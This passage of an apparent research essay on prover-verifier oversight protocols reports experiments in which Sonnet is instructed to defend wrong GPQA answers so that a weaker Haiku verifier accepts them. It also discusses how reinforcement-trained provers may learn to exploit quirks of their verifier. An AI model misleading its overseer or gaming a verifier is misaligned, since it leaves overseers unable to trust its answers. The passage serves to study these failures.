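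The Gemini pair on GPQA was near that limit. The prover's first answer was wrong on only 8 of the 198 questions, so the verifier had few errors to catch. It withheld 86 final answers, 78 of which were right. Haiku on HLE was at the opposite extreme, with a verifier that lacked the knowledge to use the prover's arguments. Only the pairs in between gained much from the exchange. This fits the graph task, where the prover helped verifiers of intermediate ability most.

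The performance gap between the two models on the particular task is what matters, and neither model's size determines it. Anyone repeating the code experiment with 2026 models would have to measure both models' solo accuracy first, and probably plant harder bugs. Keeping only the bugs that the verifier misses would be a mistake, because it would artificially lower the solo baseline. A different model of similar strength could filter the bugs instead.

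### Better arguments and better lies

A stronger prover can help a verifier by explaining more clearly, but it can also mislead the verifier by defending falsehoods more convincingly. Zhang and colleagues tested the second effect by giving Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA questions and telling it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, which had not been told this, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1 percent. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 percent, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

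Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15 percent), a larger share than in the deception tests. The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The deception tests covered every question, including easy ones where a wrong answer is hard to defend. Honest mistakes occur where the wrong answer is plausible enough to mislead Sonnet, and it is likely to mislead a weaker model too. Tests that instruct the prover to lie may therefore underestimate how often a verifier accepts a strong model's errors.

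The HLE runs in *Trust but Verify* hint at the same pattern. With Opus 4.6 as prover and Sonnet 4.6 as verifier, the system reported 67 percent of the answers, but only 41 percent of these were right. It reported about 200 wrong answers, compared with 134 for the Sonnet and Haiku pair, although Opus was right twice as often as Sonnet. This is weak evidence about persuasion because both models changed between the runs and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the records for the Opus pair don't show whether the prover changed its answer.

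A stronger prover makes fewer mistakes, so the reported answers can become more accurate even while the verifier accepts a larger share of the prover's wrong answers. This higher acceptance rate would matter once the prover had an incentive to deceive.

### Training both sides with reinforcement learning

The code experiment used expert iteration, which discards failed rollouts. Reinforcement learning also trains on them. Kim and Lee train their translators with a variant, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which samples several outputs for the same input and credits each with its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four outputs receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, their credits are 0.53, 0, −0.27 and −0.27. The model becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last two. Expert iteration with a cut-off at 0.5 would train the model equally on the first two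 and discard the rest.

The difference could make the results better or worse. A verifier would learn from programs it keeps misjudging, but the prover would also search harder for messages the verifier accepts, including ones that exploit a quirk of the verifier. Kim and Lee train the two sides on separate halves of the data and penalise outputs that don't fit a translator's assigned role. In their game, the verifier scores a finished text without asking questions.

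Other recent systems train part of the exchange. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes provers with 7 billion parameters that learn to call the Lean proof checker while they reason. Early in training, they began using it on almost every problem. Lean checks proofs exactly, so a prover gains nothing by being persuasive. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used a set-up similar to debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

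*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. Training it only to judge also made it better at solving. If this holds for separate verifiers too, training a verifier narrows the gap in ability between prover and verifier that the protocols are meant to bridge. That would be consistent with the code experiment, where the solo verifier improved greatly under stabilised training.

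None of these systems trains a verifier to ask a series of questions, and none was used to compare the five protocols from the code experiment. They show that joint training works at larger scale for single messages and critiques, but they don't show how cross-examination or debate would rank after joint training.

All of this training needs claims with known answers, and Merlin-Bench suggests a way to get more of them. For any problem in PSPACE, there is an interactive proof for "yes" and another for "no". Shu and colleagues propose asking an agent to prove both answers and counting only cases where exactly one verifier accepts. The accepted answer is then correct, with an error probability of at most about one in four million, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. They haven't used this mode for their scores, and it works only for exactly defined problems, but it could supply labelled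 examples for training a learned verifier.

### Agents that can run the program

The agents in the code experiment could only exchange text, while current models often work with tools. On 18 of Merlin-Bench's certificate cases, Sol passed 12 when it could run code and 2 when it couldn't, and Terra passed 10 and 2. Results from a text-only prover may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would perform with tools.

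In the code task, tools would make the most difference to the verifier. If it can run the program and tell what the right output is, one failing input from the prover is enough to show that the program is wrong, and a second prover or a longer conversation adds little. For correct programs, the verifier would still depend on an argument about the code.
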